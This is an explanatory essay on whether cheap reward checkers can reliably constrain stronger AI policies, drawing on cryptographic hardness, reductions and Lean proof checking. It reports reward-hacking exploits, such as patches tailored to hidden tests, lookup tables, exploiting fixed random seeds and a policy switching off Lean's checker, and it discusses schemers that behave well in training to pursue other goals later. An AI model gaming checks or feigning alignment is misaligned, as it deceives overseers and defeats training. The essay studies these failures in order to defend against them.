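# Can Computational Hardness Let Weak Reward Checkers Bind Stronger AI Policies?

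## What it would mean for a weak checker to bind a stronger policy

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a scoring process gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies train language models this way for tasks such as writing software and solving mathematical problems. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that takes in a situation and picks an action or an answer. The *environment* is everything the policy acts on, including the task statement, files and tools. An *episode* is roughly one attempt, from start to score.

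The *reward checker* is the program, model or person that decides how much reward an answer earns. It is often weaker than the policy. It has to run on every episode, so developers choose something quick and inexpensive, such as a test script, a small model or a contractor who spends ten minutes on each answer. Training then makes the policy better at whatever the checker rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. Cryptography deals with a similar imbalance. A device with little computing power can protect a message against an attacker with far more, because breaking the protection would mean solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in feasible time. Before asking whether reward checking can have similar protection, we need to define exactly what the checker would have to achieve.

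### A coding environment and its exploits

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way to build a training environment for programming. Developers pick a problem that the maintainers of a public software project once fixed. They reset the code to its state before the fix and give the policy the written report of the problem (the "issue"). The policy then edits the code and earns its reward if the result passes a set of hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' fixed version.

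Suppose the issue asks for a security option that makes a program refuse untrusted arguments, and the hidden tests try two such arguments. A correct patch refuses untrusted arguments in general, but a patch that checks only for the two in the tests also passes and earns the same reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, set a language model to attack a current coding benchmark and found a patch like this, along with a "query rewriter" that was just a table of the sixteen queries in the tests.

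Such a patch is an *exploit*, an answer that the checker rewards even though it fails the task's intent. When the checker rewards an exploit, it makes a *false acceptance*. Exploits also appear when nobody asks for them. Rajan examined 873 solutions that the builders of a public training set had kept because they passed the tests. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes. A language model reviewed those differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 solutions to be wrong fixes and the remaining differences to be harmless or unclear.

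Some exploits leave no trace in the final answer. *Coding or Cheating?* focuses on policies that find the published fix in the environment instead of working it out. The resulting patch may be correct, so to count this as cheating, we have to treat the whole record of the episode as the "answer", not just the patch.

### A definition with a budget in it

Let R be the intended relation between tasks and answers: the pair (x, y) belongs to R exactly when y is an answer to task x that the task-setter meant to reward. Let V be the checker, and let t be a budget, covering the computing and the attempts that a policy can spend. V *binds* policies of budget t, with error δ, if every policy within that budget satisfies

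Pr[ V accepts (x, y) and (x, y) is not in R ] ≤ δ.

The probability is over the choice of task and the randomness of both the policy and the checker. "Every policy" includes policies built solely to cheat, so a good record with one model does not establish the bound.

The budget has to cover training as well as answering, because training is a search through possible behaviours and the finished policy keeps any exploits the search found. Even if δ is one in a million, a training run of a hundred million episodes can produce a hundred false acceptances on average, and the training algorithm reinforces each of them.

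A checker that rejects everything meets the bound trivially, so a useful checker must also accept most correct answers. Real checkers can fail to do this. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming issues. The audit found that in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks, the tests rejected correct solutions.

Under this definition, an environment is ungameable only by policies with a stated budget. Earlier theory left the budget out. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward ungameable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that this condition almost never holds across all policies.

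Rajan's measurements show that a stronger model can exploit the same tests much more often. Rajan asked a language model to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would pass the tests without solving the issue, then ran each passing patch beside the reference fix to see whether the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an exploit on 11 tasks, or 22.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model given the same instructions, produced one on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%.

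These rates probably overstate the danger to a real training run. The attacker saw the first thirty lines of the reference fix, which a policy in training would not see, and Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0% without them. Some patches that differ from the reference may also be legitimate alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for the weaker model and 21.8% for the stronger. The gap between attackers remains, but it is a gap in skill rather than in a measured amount of computing, which suggests that t will be hard to determine.

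Developers already use an informal version of the definition. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, describes a "hack agent" that probed coding environments for leaks and weaknesses. The developers patched what it found and ran it again, until it could find no successful exploit in any environment. This is decent evidence that the environments resist attackers like the hack agent, but much weaker evidence that they resist a policy that ends its training more capable than the hack agent.

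### Three ways the error can be small

The simplest case is a checker that never accepts a bad answer. A filled-in Sudoku grid is correct if every row, column and box contains each digit once and the printed clues are unchanged. A short program can check this and reject every wrong grid, so δ is zero even for a policy with unlimited computing power. This guarantee assumes that the program runs as written. Rajan reports one task in which the attacker got a false proof past Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, by switching off the part that does the checking.

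A checker can also be safe when bad answers would pass, provided that finding one takes more computation than the policy has. For example, a checker might hold only a 256-bit fingerprint of the correct output file and accept any file whose fingerprint matches. Possible files vastly outnumber possible fingerprints, so wrong files with the right fingerprint must exist, but for a well-designed fingerprint function, nobody knows a feasible way to produce one. Goldreich, in *Computational Complexity*, describes cryptography as the study of systems like this, which are "easy to use but hard to abuse". The protection depends on t, since an attacker with enough computing power would find a wrong file that passes. It also depends on a *hardness assumption*, the unproved belief that no feasible algorithm solves a given problem on typical instances. Cryptographers tie their systems to such assumptions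 by a *reduction*, a procedure that would turn any successful attack into a solution of the hard problem.

The patch that rejects only two arguments is also a bad answer that passes, but it takes only a minute to write. An ordinary test suite accepts many wrong programs, and these are hard to find only if the policy doesn't have the test inputs.

The remaining route is random checking. Suppose a policy must fill in a table of 10,000 computed values, and the checker can recompute only 200 of them. If the checker picks the 200 at random after the policy has committed to its table, and a tenth of the entries are wrong, the chance that every sampled entry is right is less than one in a billion. Being cleverer doesn't help the policy, because it can't know which entries the checker will pick. But a policy that corrupts a single entry escapes 98% of the time. Spot checks are strong only when cheating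 requires errors in many entries, and much of the theory of proofs is about how to force this. Goldreich notes that every proof can be put in a form where a randomised checker reads only a constant number of bits.

The choices must also be unpredictable. Goldreich attributes the added power of interactive proofs, in which a checker questions a prover, to the randomness of the questions. If the prover could work out the questions beforehand, it could hand over a written transcript instead. Some solutions in coding environments have exploited predictable randomness. One patch in the training data that Rajan audited recognised the state of the tests' random number generator and returned answers from a prepared table. In another task, a decoder was supposed to recover a hidden text from simulated DNA but instead regenerated the text from the grader's fixed random seed.

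An exact check and an unpredictable spot check work even against a policy with unlimited computing power. Only the third protection, which relies on exploits taking too much computation, needs a hardness assumption, and unlimited computing power would defeat it.

### Finding, checking and certificates

Weak checkers have a chance of binding stronger policies because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8,633 by hand means trying one divisor after another, but someone given 89 and 97 can confirm them with a single multiplication. The pair is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer with far less work than finding it would take.

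Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the comparison exact. A method counts as efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, considers relations R whose answers have length at most polynomial in the length of the task, and defines two classes. R belongs to "Polynomial-time Check" if an efficient algorithm can decide whether any given pair (x, y) is in R. It belongs to "Polynomial-time Find" if an efficient algorithm can take any x and either produce a y with (x, y) in R or report correctly that none exists.

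The claim that checking is easier than finding means that at least one relation is in Polynomial-time Check but not in Polynomial-time Find, which is one form of the statement P ≠ NP. The better-known form is about yes-or-no questions. P contains those that an efficient algorithm can decide, and NP contains those whose "yes" answers have certificates that an efficient algorithm can check. *The P vs. NP Problem* (Vadhan, 2021) shows that the two forms are equivalent. The main step is to construct a solution to a logical formula using a machine that only decides whether a solution exists, by fixing one variable at a time and using the machine to check after each whether a solution remains. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

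An exact checker is safe because it is exact. The Sudoku program would reject every wrong grid even if P equalled NP, so P ≠ NP is not the guarantee that weak checkers need. The gap in difficulty between finding a solution and checking one explains only why such a checker can use little compute.

For a checker that accepts some bad answers, the relevant difficulty is finding a bad answer that passes. The difficulty of the honest task is no substitute and can make matters worse, since a policy that cannot find the correct fix has more to gain from the two-argument trick. A test suite checks the relation "passes these tests", which may be in Polynomial-time Check, but the intended relation is "fixes the problem". P ≠ NP implies nothing about how far apart these two relations are.

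P ≠ NP is also too weak an assumption to show that a checker can bind a stronger policy. It implies that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of certain problems, but efficient algorithms could still solve most instances that arise in practice. Vadhan remarks that secure cryptography seems to require stronger assumptions, and a checker that relies on exploits being computationally hard to find would need them too.

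Checking a proposal is not always easier than making one, either. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks suit reinforcement learning, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test for whether it helps people. The essay points out that preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark or a broad set of tests makes code quick to check. An answer key gives an exact check when a problem has one right answer, but tests do so only if they cover everything that matters, and the exploits relied on gaps in that coverage.

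### Reward ties and motives

Much of the interest in binding comes from worries about scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "schemer" for a model that understands its training and aims for high reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. It calls a model a "training saint" if it pursues exactly what training rewards, such as collecting gold coins when coins earn reward. Both can score well, but whether the schemer can score better depends on the checker.

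If a checker gives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise, a policy's average reward is the probability of a correct answer that the checker accepts, plus the probability of a false acceptance. If the checker binds at budget t, false acceptances contribute at most δ for any policy within that budget. A model that optimizes for reward can therefore get at most δ more per episode, on average, than an equally skilled model that simply does the task. When δ is near zero, the two get almost the same average reward.

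A checker with exploitable errors gives some unintended motivations more reward than the intended one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding policy whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from another model. A policy that cares only about passing the correct tests earns less than one that also passes the mistaken tests and flatters the scoring model. Training then favours unintended motivations, including scheming and simply seeking reward.

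Training could still produce a schemer without that advantage. When rewards are equal, the outcome depends on other tendencies of the training process, and Carlsmith reviews arguments in both directions. The counting argument for schemers is that a model could want paperclips, staples or almost anything else in the long run and have the same reason to behave well in training, whereas only a narrow set of goals makes a saint. Carlsmith takes this seriously but doubts the strict version. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step could rule out half the remaining goals, a preference against schemers worth a hundred steps would cancel the difference. He also thinks schemers may be at a disadvantage because they must do extra reasoning about how present obedience serves later plans. That disadvantage could be small, but it seems more likely to matter where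 scheming brings no extra reward to offset it. This is the best reason to care about binding in connection with scheming, though a modest one.

*Physics of RL*, a post on toy models of how reward-seeking emerges, introduces the idea that training may improve some motivations more easily than others. A policy that reasons explicitly about reward might raise its score faster and so gain influence early, even if an honest policy would eventually have reached the same score.

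A checker can bound a policy's answers without bounding its motives. Carlsmith reproduces a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues (2019) in which developers train a robot to go to location A. The robot wants to go to B but knows that training would alter this goal if it showed, so it walks to A every time until training ends. A checker that verifies the robot's position perfectly has δ = 0 and fully meets the definition, but the robot still goes to B afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* raises the same difficulty for honesty, since a model may be truthful because it is honest or because it has noticed a test.

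Telling such cases apart requires evidence beyond the accepted answers. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model, during a test about falsifying a survey, worked out which response would earn the best grade. Another model might have given the same response out of honesty, and a checker that reads only responses would have given both the same reward.

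## How cryptography holds off attackers stronger than its designers

For about fifty years, cryptographers have designed systems that are safe because breaking them takes too much computation, even for attackers with far more computers than the people they attack. Cryptographers describe the attack as a game with an exact rule for winning. They limit the attacker's computing power but assume nothing about the attacker's methods. Then they prove that anyone who wins within that limit could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in feasible time.

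### Attacks as games

Digital signatures are a good example because a very weak computer can check them. Suppose a bank wants to sign payment instructions so that anyone can confirm a signature but only the bank can produce one. *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin, 1979) proposed a way to do this based on squaring numbers. The bank picks two large primes p and q at random, publishes their product N and keeps p and q secret. To sign a message, it converts the message into a number m by a public procedure, then finds a *square root of m modulo N*, which is a number y whose square leaves remainder m when divided by N.

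Anyone can check the signature with one multiplication and one division. The bank can find y quickly because it knows p and q. Nobody knows a feasible way to find y from N alone when the primes are large enough.

The forger's task becomes a game:

1. The designer picks p and q at random, publishes N and gives the attacker a random m that has a square root modulo N.
2. The attacker computes for at most T steps and returns a number y.
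3. The attacker wins if y² leaves remainder m when divided by N.

The scheme is secure at budget T, with error ε, if no attacker within that budget wins with probability above ε. This has the same form as the definition of binding, with the attacker in place of the policy. The attacker could be a simple program, a team of mathematicians or an AI model.

Squaring modulo N is a candidate for a *one-way function*, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Formally, f is one-way if it meets two conditions. First, an efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x. Second, if we pick a random n-bit string x and give f(x) to any efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, the algorithm has only a negligible chance of returning some x′ with f(x′) = f(x), where x′ need not be the original x. A chance is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/nᶜ for all large enough n. The chance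 is averaged over random inputs, so a function that is hard to reverse on only a few inputs does not qualify.

Anyone who knows p and q has a shortcut for reversing squaring modulo N. Cryptographers call this shortcut a *trapdoor*.

### Turning a forger into a factoring machine

Rabin proved that anyone who can find square roots modulo N can also find the factors of N. The proof is a reduction short enough to carry out in full with N = 77.

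Suppose we have a machine that finds square roots modulo 77, and we want to use it to factor 77. We pick a random number, say 2, and keep it secret. We square it and give the machine the result, 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave remainder 4 when divided by 77, namely 2, 9, 68 and 75. For instance, 9² is 81, which is 77 + 4. The machine returns one of these four numbers.

Say it returns 9. The squares of 9 and 2 leave the same remainder, so 77 must divide their difference:

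9² − 2² = (9 − 2)(9 + 2) = 7 × 11.

Neither bracket is a multiple of 77, so the two prime factors of 77 must divide different brackets. We can find one by computing the greatest common divisor of 9 − 2 and 77, which is 7. Computers can find greatest common divisors quickly even for numbers with thousands of digits.

The answer 68 works too, since 68 − 2 = 66 and the greatest common divisor of 66 and 77 is 11. The other two answers don't reveal a factor. If the machine returns 2, the difference is zero. If it returns 75, both primes divide 75 + 2 = 77, and 75 − 2 = 73 has no common factor with 77.

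So two of the four possible answers reveal a factor. The machine can't avoid them, because it receives only the number 4, and we were equally likely to have started from any of the four roots. Whichever root it returns, two of our four possible secrets would give us a factor, so we have a 50% chance of getting one even if the machine is designed to thwart us. If we repeat the procedure with a new secret each time, the chance of twenty failures in a row is below one in a million.

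The argument is the same for large N. Rabin showed that if the machine takes F steps per root, we can factor N in about 2F steps on average, plus a little time to compute common divisors. Any fast forger would therefore give us a fast way to factor, so if nobody can factor N in feasible time, nobody can find these square roots in feasible time either, even by methods nobody has thought of yet. A reduction like this covers every attacker within the budget, whereas running a hack agent against a coding environment shows only how that agent performs.

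The proof also covers attackers who succeed only occasionally. If the machine works on one number in a thousand, we can keep trying fresh secrets until one yields the factors, which takes about 2,000 runs instead of two, or about 33 hours at a minute per run. Rabin thought this mattered commercially, because if forging were easy for even one percent of messages, a criminal could have a computer search those messages for useful payment instructions. Training a policy on millions of tasks and reinforcing whatever earns reward is a similar search, so a checker that is hard to fool only on most tasks gives limited protection.

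RSA, an earlier scheme that also uses a product of two primes, has no proof like this. Anyone who can factor that product can break RSA, but Rabin pointed out that breaking it could be easier than factoring, since someone might decode its messages without finding the primes.

A reduction moves all the doubt about a system onto one question that many people can study, which is whether the underlying problem is hard. The reduction does not prove that it is. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many public-key schemes, we can prove that an efficient attack would solve a particular mathematical problem, but we don't know how hard that problem is. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, benwr (2026) makes the same point about the whole field, which relies on problems that people only suspect are difficult.

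### Attacks outside the game

The forger in the game above receives only N and m. A real forger might first persuade the bank to sign some messages. This can break the scheme, because the bank signs a number by finding its square root modulo N. If an attacker secretly picks 2 and gets the bank to sign 4, the same calculation that proves the scheme secure in the game gives the attacker a one-in-two chance of learning a factor of 77.

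Rabin anticipated this risk, so in his scheme the bank adds a random suffix to each message and scrambles the result before taking the root. A 60-bit suffix gives about 2^60 possible values for the number the bank signs, so the attacker has no effective control over it. Cryptographers now usually include such requests in the game by letting the forger ask for signatures on messages of its choice and requiring it to forge a signature on a new message.

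An attacker can also exploit mistakes made by the bank's computer. To find a square root quickly, the bank works separately with each prime and combines the results. Suppose it signs the number 4 with N = 77. It correctly gets 2 modulo 7, but a hardware glitch makes it get 3 modulo 11, where the right answers are 2 and 9. The combined signature is 58. The square of 58 is 3,364, and subtracting 4 leaves 3,360, which is a multiple of 7 but not of 11. Anyone who sees the faulty signature can compute the greatest common divisor of 3,360 and 77 and learn the secret prime 7. Rabin's theorem remains true, but it assumes that the bank never releases such a number. An attacker might also use a *side channel*, a physical leak such as the time or electricity the computer uses while it handles the secret primes.

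Such practical failures can matter more than weaknesses in the mathematics. When a new theoretical attack on a family of encryption schemes appeared in November 2026, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations using them to change nothing for now. He judged that they were more likely to expose their data through a mistake in a rushed change than through the attack.

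In reinforcement learning, the part of the system outside the game can be very large. A forger normally sees only what the bank sends out, but a coding policy works inside an environment full of files and tools. Neither the policy that switched off Lean's proof checking nor the policies that found the published fix were solving a hard problem. A proof that a checker's mathematics is sound would not have stopped them unless the game used in the proof included everything the policy could read and change.

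### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P ≠ NP concerns only the *worst case*, so one rare family of hard instances would be enough to make it true. Impagliazzo (1995) points out in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* that two problems can be equally hard in the worst case even though one is easy on most instances that arise in practice.

Factoring shows the difference. More than three quarters of whole numbers are divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, so a key made from a random number would usually have an obvious factor. The difficult cases are products of two large primes of similar size, so the bank chooses one of those. Cryptography needs a method for generating instances that are hard *on average*, meaning that an attacker fails on nearly all the instances the method produces.

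The designer usually needs to know the solutions too. The bank must sign its own messages, and a website that tests a user's identity must pose a problem the user can answer. Impagliazzo observes that a problem nobody can answer does not help tell a legitimate user from an eavesdropper.

Cryptographers usually construct a hard problem from its solution. The essay *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of generating two 1,000-digit primes and multiplying them. Whoever does this knows the factors, but nobody else can feasibly recover them from the product. One-way functions generalize this method. The designer picks x, computes f(x) and asks for an input that gives f(x), already knowing one answer.

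### Five possible worlds

Nobody has proved that problems of this kind exist. Impagliazzo described five worlds that could turn out to be ours, and illustrated them with a contest between a weak examiner and a stronger solver. In a well-known story, a schoolteacher told the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss did it easily. Impagliazzo imagines that the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards, so he can use only problems with short solutions that are easy to check.

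In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something close to it holds, and Grouse has no chance against Gauss, who can turn any method for checking a solution into a method for finding one. One-way functions cannot exist here because finding an x with f(x) = y is a search for something easy to check (Andrews 2011, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*).

In *Heuristica*, hard instances exist, but finding them is also hard. Grouse might need a week to think of a problem that would take Gauss more than a day, and a year to think of one that would take more than a month. Such problems are little use for security, because attackers are usually willing to spend much more on breaking a system than its users will spend each time they use it.

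In *Pessiland*, many problems are hard on average and Grouse can produce them easily, but there are no one-way functions. Grouse can therefore stump Gauss but cannot solve the problems himself. If a procedure used random bits to create a problem together with its solution, the map from the bits to the problem would be easy to compute. Without one-way functions, Gauss could reverse that map to find bits that produce the same problem, then run the procedure on them to get the solution.

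Grouse finally wins in *Minicrypt*, where one-way functions exist. He picks x, writes f(x) on the board for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for an input that produces it. Digital signatures are possible in this world, and so is encryption between people who already share a secret. In *Cryptomania*, two people can also agree on a secret while everyone listens. Grouse and a favourite pupil could talk openly in class and end up with a problem that both can answer but Gauss, who heard the whole conversation, cannot.

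*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) confirms that we still don't know which world is ours. Ruling out Heuristica would require a proof that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, some are also hard on average, and even then Pessiland would remain possible. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes progress on a related question about a larger class of problems, the polynomial hierarchy. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then all of them have worst-case algorithms that take about 2^(n/log n) steps on inputs of length n. That is far slower than the efficient algorithms a full answer would require. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues also prove that a whole family of standard proof techniques cannot close the gap.

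Which of the five worlds we live in matters for reward checking only if a checker relies on exploits being hard to find. Such a checker would fail in Algorithmica if an efficient test could recognise the exploits, because the policy could then find one efficiently. Exact checks and unpredictable spot checks work in all five worlds.

Pessiland is less clear-cut. Hard problems without known solutions might be enough there, since a reward designer does not need to know any exploits, only that they are hard to find. But the designer would have essentially no ready-made tools from classical cryptography. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes that almost all of those tools imply that one-way functions exist, and in Pessiland they do not.

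Impagliazzo also assumes that if a fast algorithm exists, the inhabitants know about it. But we could live in Algorithmica without having found the algorithm. Cryptography would then keep working until a person or an AI system found it.

### The defender's advantages

Cryptographers succeed against stronger attackers partly because they choose the conditions the attackers face. People who design rewards for AI training have some of the same advantages.

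Cryptography relies partly on a secret that the attacker doesn't have. A bank that signs messages, for example, draws its primes at random from a set so large that guessing them is hopeless, and a well-designed scheme lets it issue signatures for years without revealing them. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything else about the system. A reward designer can have an equally good secret by using fresh random numbers to choose which entries of a long answer to check.

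Hidden tests are a weaker secret. People write them to cover the cases a sensible programmer would think of, so a capable policy can often guess them. Rewards also leak information about them. Suppose a test passes only if some number in the answer is at least a hidden threshold between 1 and a million. A solver who sees the result of each submission can find the threshold in 20 attempts by halving the range each time. Training uses its feedback much less efficiently, but it may involve many more than 20 attempts.

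The cryptographer also chooses the problem. The bank's business doesn't require any particular N, so the bank can pick the kind that people find hardest to factor. But reward designers mostly want models to do useful work, so they take their tasks from real software projects and other human activities. Theory offers little help with such tasks. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* noted that researchers had not yet found the right techniques for applying the theory to natural problems and distributions.

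Designers can create some tasks by starting from a solution, for instance by breaking a working program and asking the policy to repair it, but this adds little security. The bank relies on square roots being hard to find, and a forger has to find one. In the repair task, a subtler bug makes the honest repair harder but may leave exploits as easy to find as before.

The bank's signature scheme separates people who know a secret from people who don't, whereas a reward checker has to separate good answers from bad ones when both may come from the same policy, with the same knowledge and computing power. Hiding a key from the policy doesn't separate them, so the designer has to make a bad answer that passes the check harder to produce than a good one, or at least too hard for the policy to produce at all.

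Cryptography's most important advantage may be its exact winning condition. The forger wins if y² leaves remainder m, and the reduction uses that equation to extract a factor. In the reward game, the policy wins if the checker accepts an answer that fails the task's intent. For tasks like "write a good research paper", nobody can state the intent exactly, so nobody can state the exact winning condition that a reduction needs.

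Cryptography helps most when the intent is exact but checking it directly takes a lot of compute. For example, the policy may have run a week-long computation that the checker lacks the compute to repeat. When an exact test takes little compute, the checker can run it without cryptography.

Finally, cryptographers benefit from decades of public attempts to solve a few shared problems. People have been inventing ciphers for millennia, and Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) recalls that many seemed unbreakable until someone broke them. An inventor's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a cipher is secure. Because many systems rely on the same few problems, every serious attempt to factor large numbers tests all the systems that depend on factoring being hard.

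This evidence has limits. In 1995, Impagliazzo wrote that people were confident factoring was hard because more than twenty years of intense research had produced no good method. Methods had improved greatly in that time, and he saw no reason to expect them to stop improving. Failed attacks are also more informative when people report them. After AI found the theoretical attack of November 2026, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, urged AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

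Reward designers have little evidence of this kind. Each new environment tends to come with its own grading script. The environment's developers may be the only people who ever attack that script, and they may do so for only a few days, with a model weaker than the one they are about to train. Components that many environments share, such as Lean and the most popular public benchmarks, are exceptions. They get attention from many outsiders, and a flaw found in one project can then be fixed for all of them.

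## The case for tasks with cheap, exact checks

For many valuable tasks, a weak checker may be enough, because a short program can separate good answers from bad ones without error. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI will master these tasks. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training:

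1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. A checker can judge a solution within seconds.
3. It can judge many solutions at the same time.
4. Its verdicts closely track the real quality of the solutions.
5. It can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, checks them and keeps improving on the best. It works on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1.

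These conditions describe how well training works, but a checker can meet them and still be unsafe. For example, hidden tests for a coding task may correlate closely with quality on ordinary patches and still accept the patch that refuses only two arguments. To bind a policy of any strength, a checker must reject every bad answer.

The hexagon problem allows a check like that. Given the positions of the eleven hexagons, a program can confirm that none overlap and that all of them lie inside the outer one. It can't confirm that no smaller outer hexagon would work, but the reward doesn't depend on that. If the reward rises as the outer hexagon shrinks, a policy can score higher only by finding a better arrangement.

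### Safety without a hardness assumption

Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36. A policy answers 12 and supplies the numbers 1 and −2 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 36, and that

1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12.

Any number that divides both 84 and 36 must also divide the left side of this equation, which equals 12. So no common divisor can be larger than 12, and the answer is right.

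To earn reward for the wrong answer 6, a policy would need whole numbers u and v for which 84u + 36v = 6. The left side is always a multiple of 12, so no such numbers exist, and more computing power wouldn't help the policy.

*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls this property *perfect soundness*. If a claim x is false, the checker V rejects it, written V(x, π) = 0, for every possible piece of evidence π. This holds however the evidence was produced, so δ in the definition of binding is zero for every budget t.

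This example needs no hardness assumption. A classical algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly, so the checker could do the whole task itself and would save little work by using the certificate. Wei gives another example, adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking takes about as much work as solving. As with the Sudoku grid, the gap between finding and checking a solution, and therefore whether P ≠ NP, affects how much work an exact check saves but not how safe the check is.

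### What a proof kernel checks

Mathematics is the best evidence that exact checks can cover difficult and valuable work. In the proof-checking program Lean, a user writes a statement in a formal language and supplies a proof. Lean treats the statement as a *type*, a description of a kind of object, and the proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B are true, then A is true" is a function that takes a proof of "A and B" and returns the part that proves A.

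Lean checks proofs with a small program called the *kernel*. The kernel computes the type of a proposed proof from a fixed set of rules and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. People normally build proofs with search programs and shortcuts, and increasingly with AI, but the kernel checks only the finished proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the soundness of the system therefore doesn't depend on those tools being correct. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their lecture notes *Lean*, see this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics.

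In November 2026, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger grids, both sums are longer but still differ only in their signs. Computers can find determinants quickly, with a method that takes a polynomial number of additions and multiplications in n, the number of rows. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that no such method exists for the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed for the permanent must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which eventually exceeds every polynomial.

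Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and no human author, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report. It came with 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a standard well beyond what mathematics journals normally require.

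Lean's kernel checks a proof of VP ≠ VNP by the same rules it applies to 2 + 2 = 4. Its developers did not know how to prove VP ≠ VNP, and the kernel contains nothing about permanents. A weak checker likewise needs to judge a stronger policy's work without knowing how to produce it.

Checking can also be fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a new kernel checks Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds using eight processor threads. At that rate, 73,000 lines would take about three seconds, though some lines take much more work to check than others.

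Lean already checks AI submissions automatically on its public leaderboard for formal mathematics. The checking tool, Comparator, takes the official theorem statement from a trusted file, so a submission can't earn credit by proving something easier. A training environment can use the same arrangement and give a reward of 1 for each accepted proof.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the task-setter intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

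With that mistake, an honest policy would get no reward, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is worse. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the new requirement for every even target from 6 upwards.

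All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement as written is true. Karazoupis then tried the pair on 999,998 even numbers and found that it actually adds up to only one of them, 6. A training environment that used a statement with this flaw would give full reward for an answer that has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

Reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. When OpenAI released a set of mathematical results in August 2026, it listed the main formal statements and the assumptions behind them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader could check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

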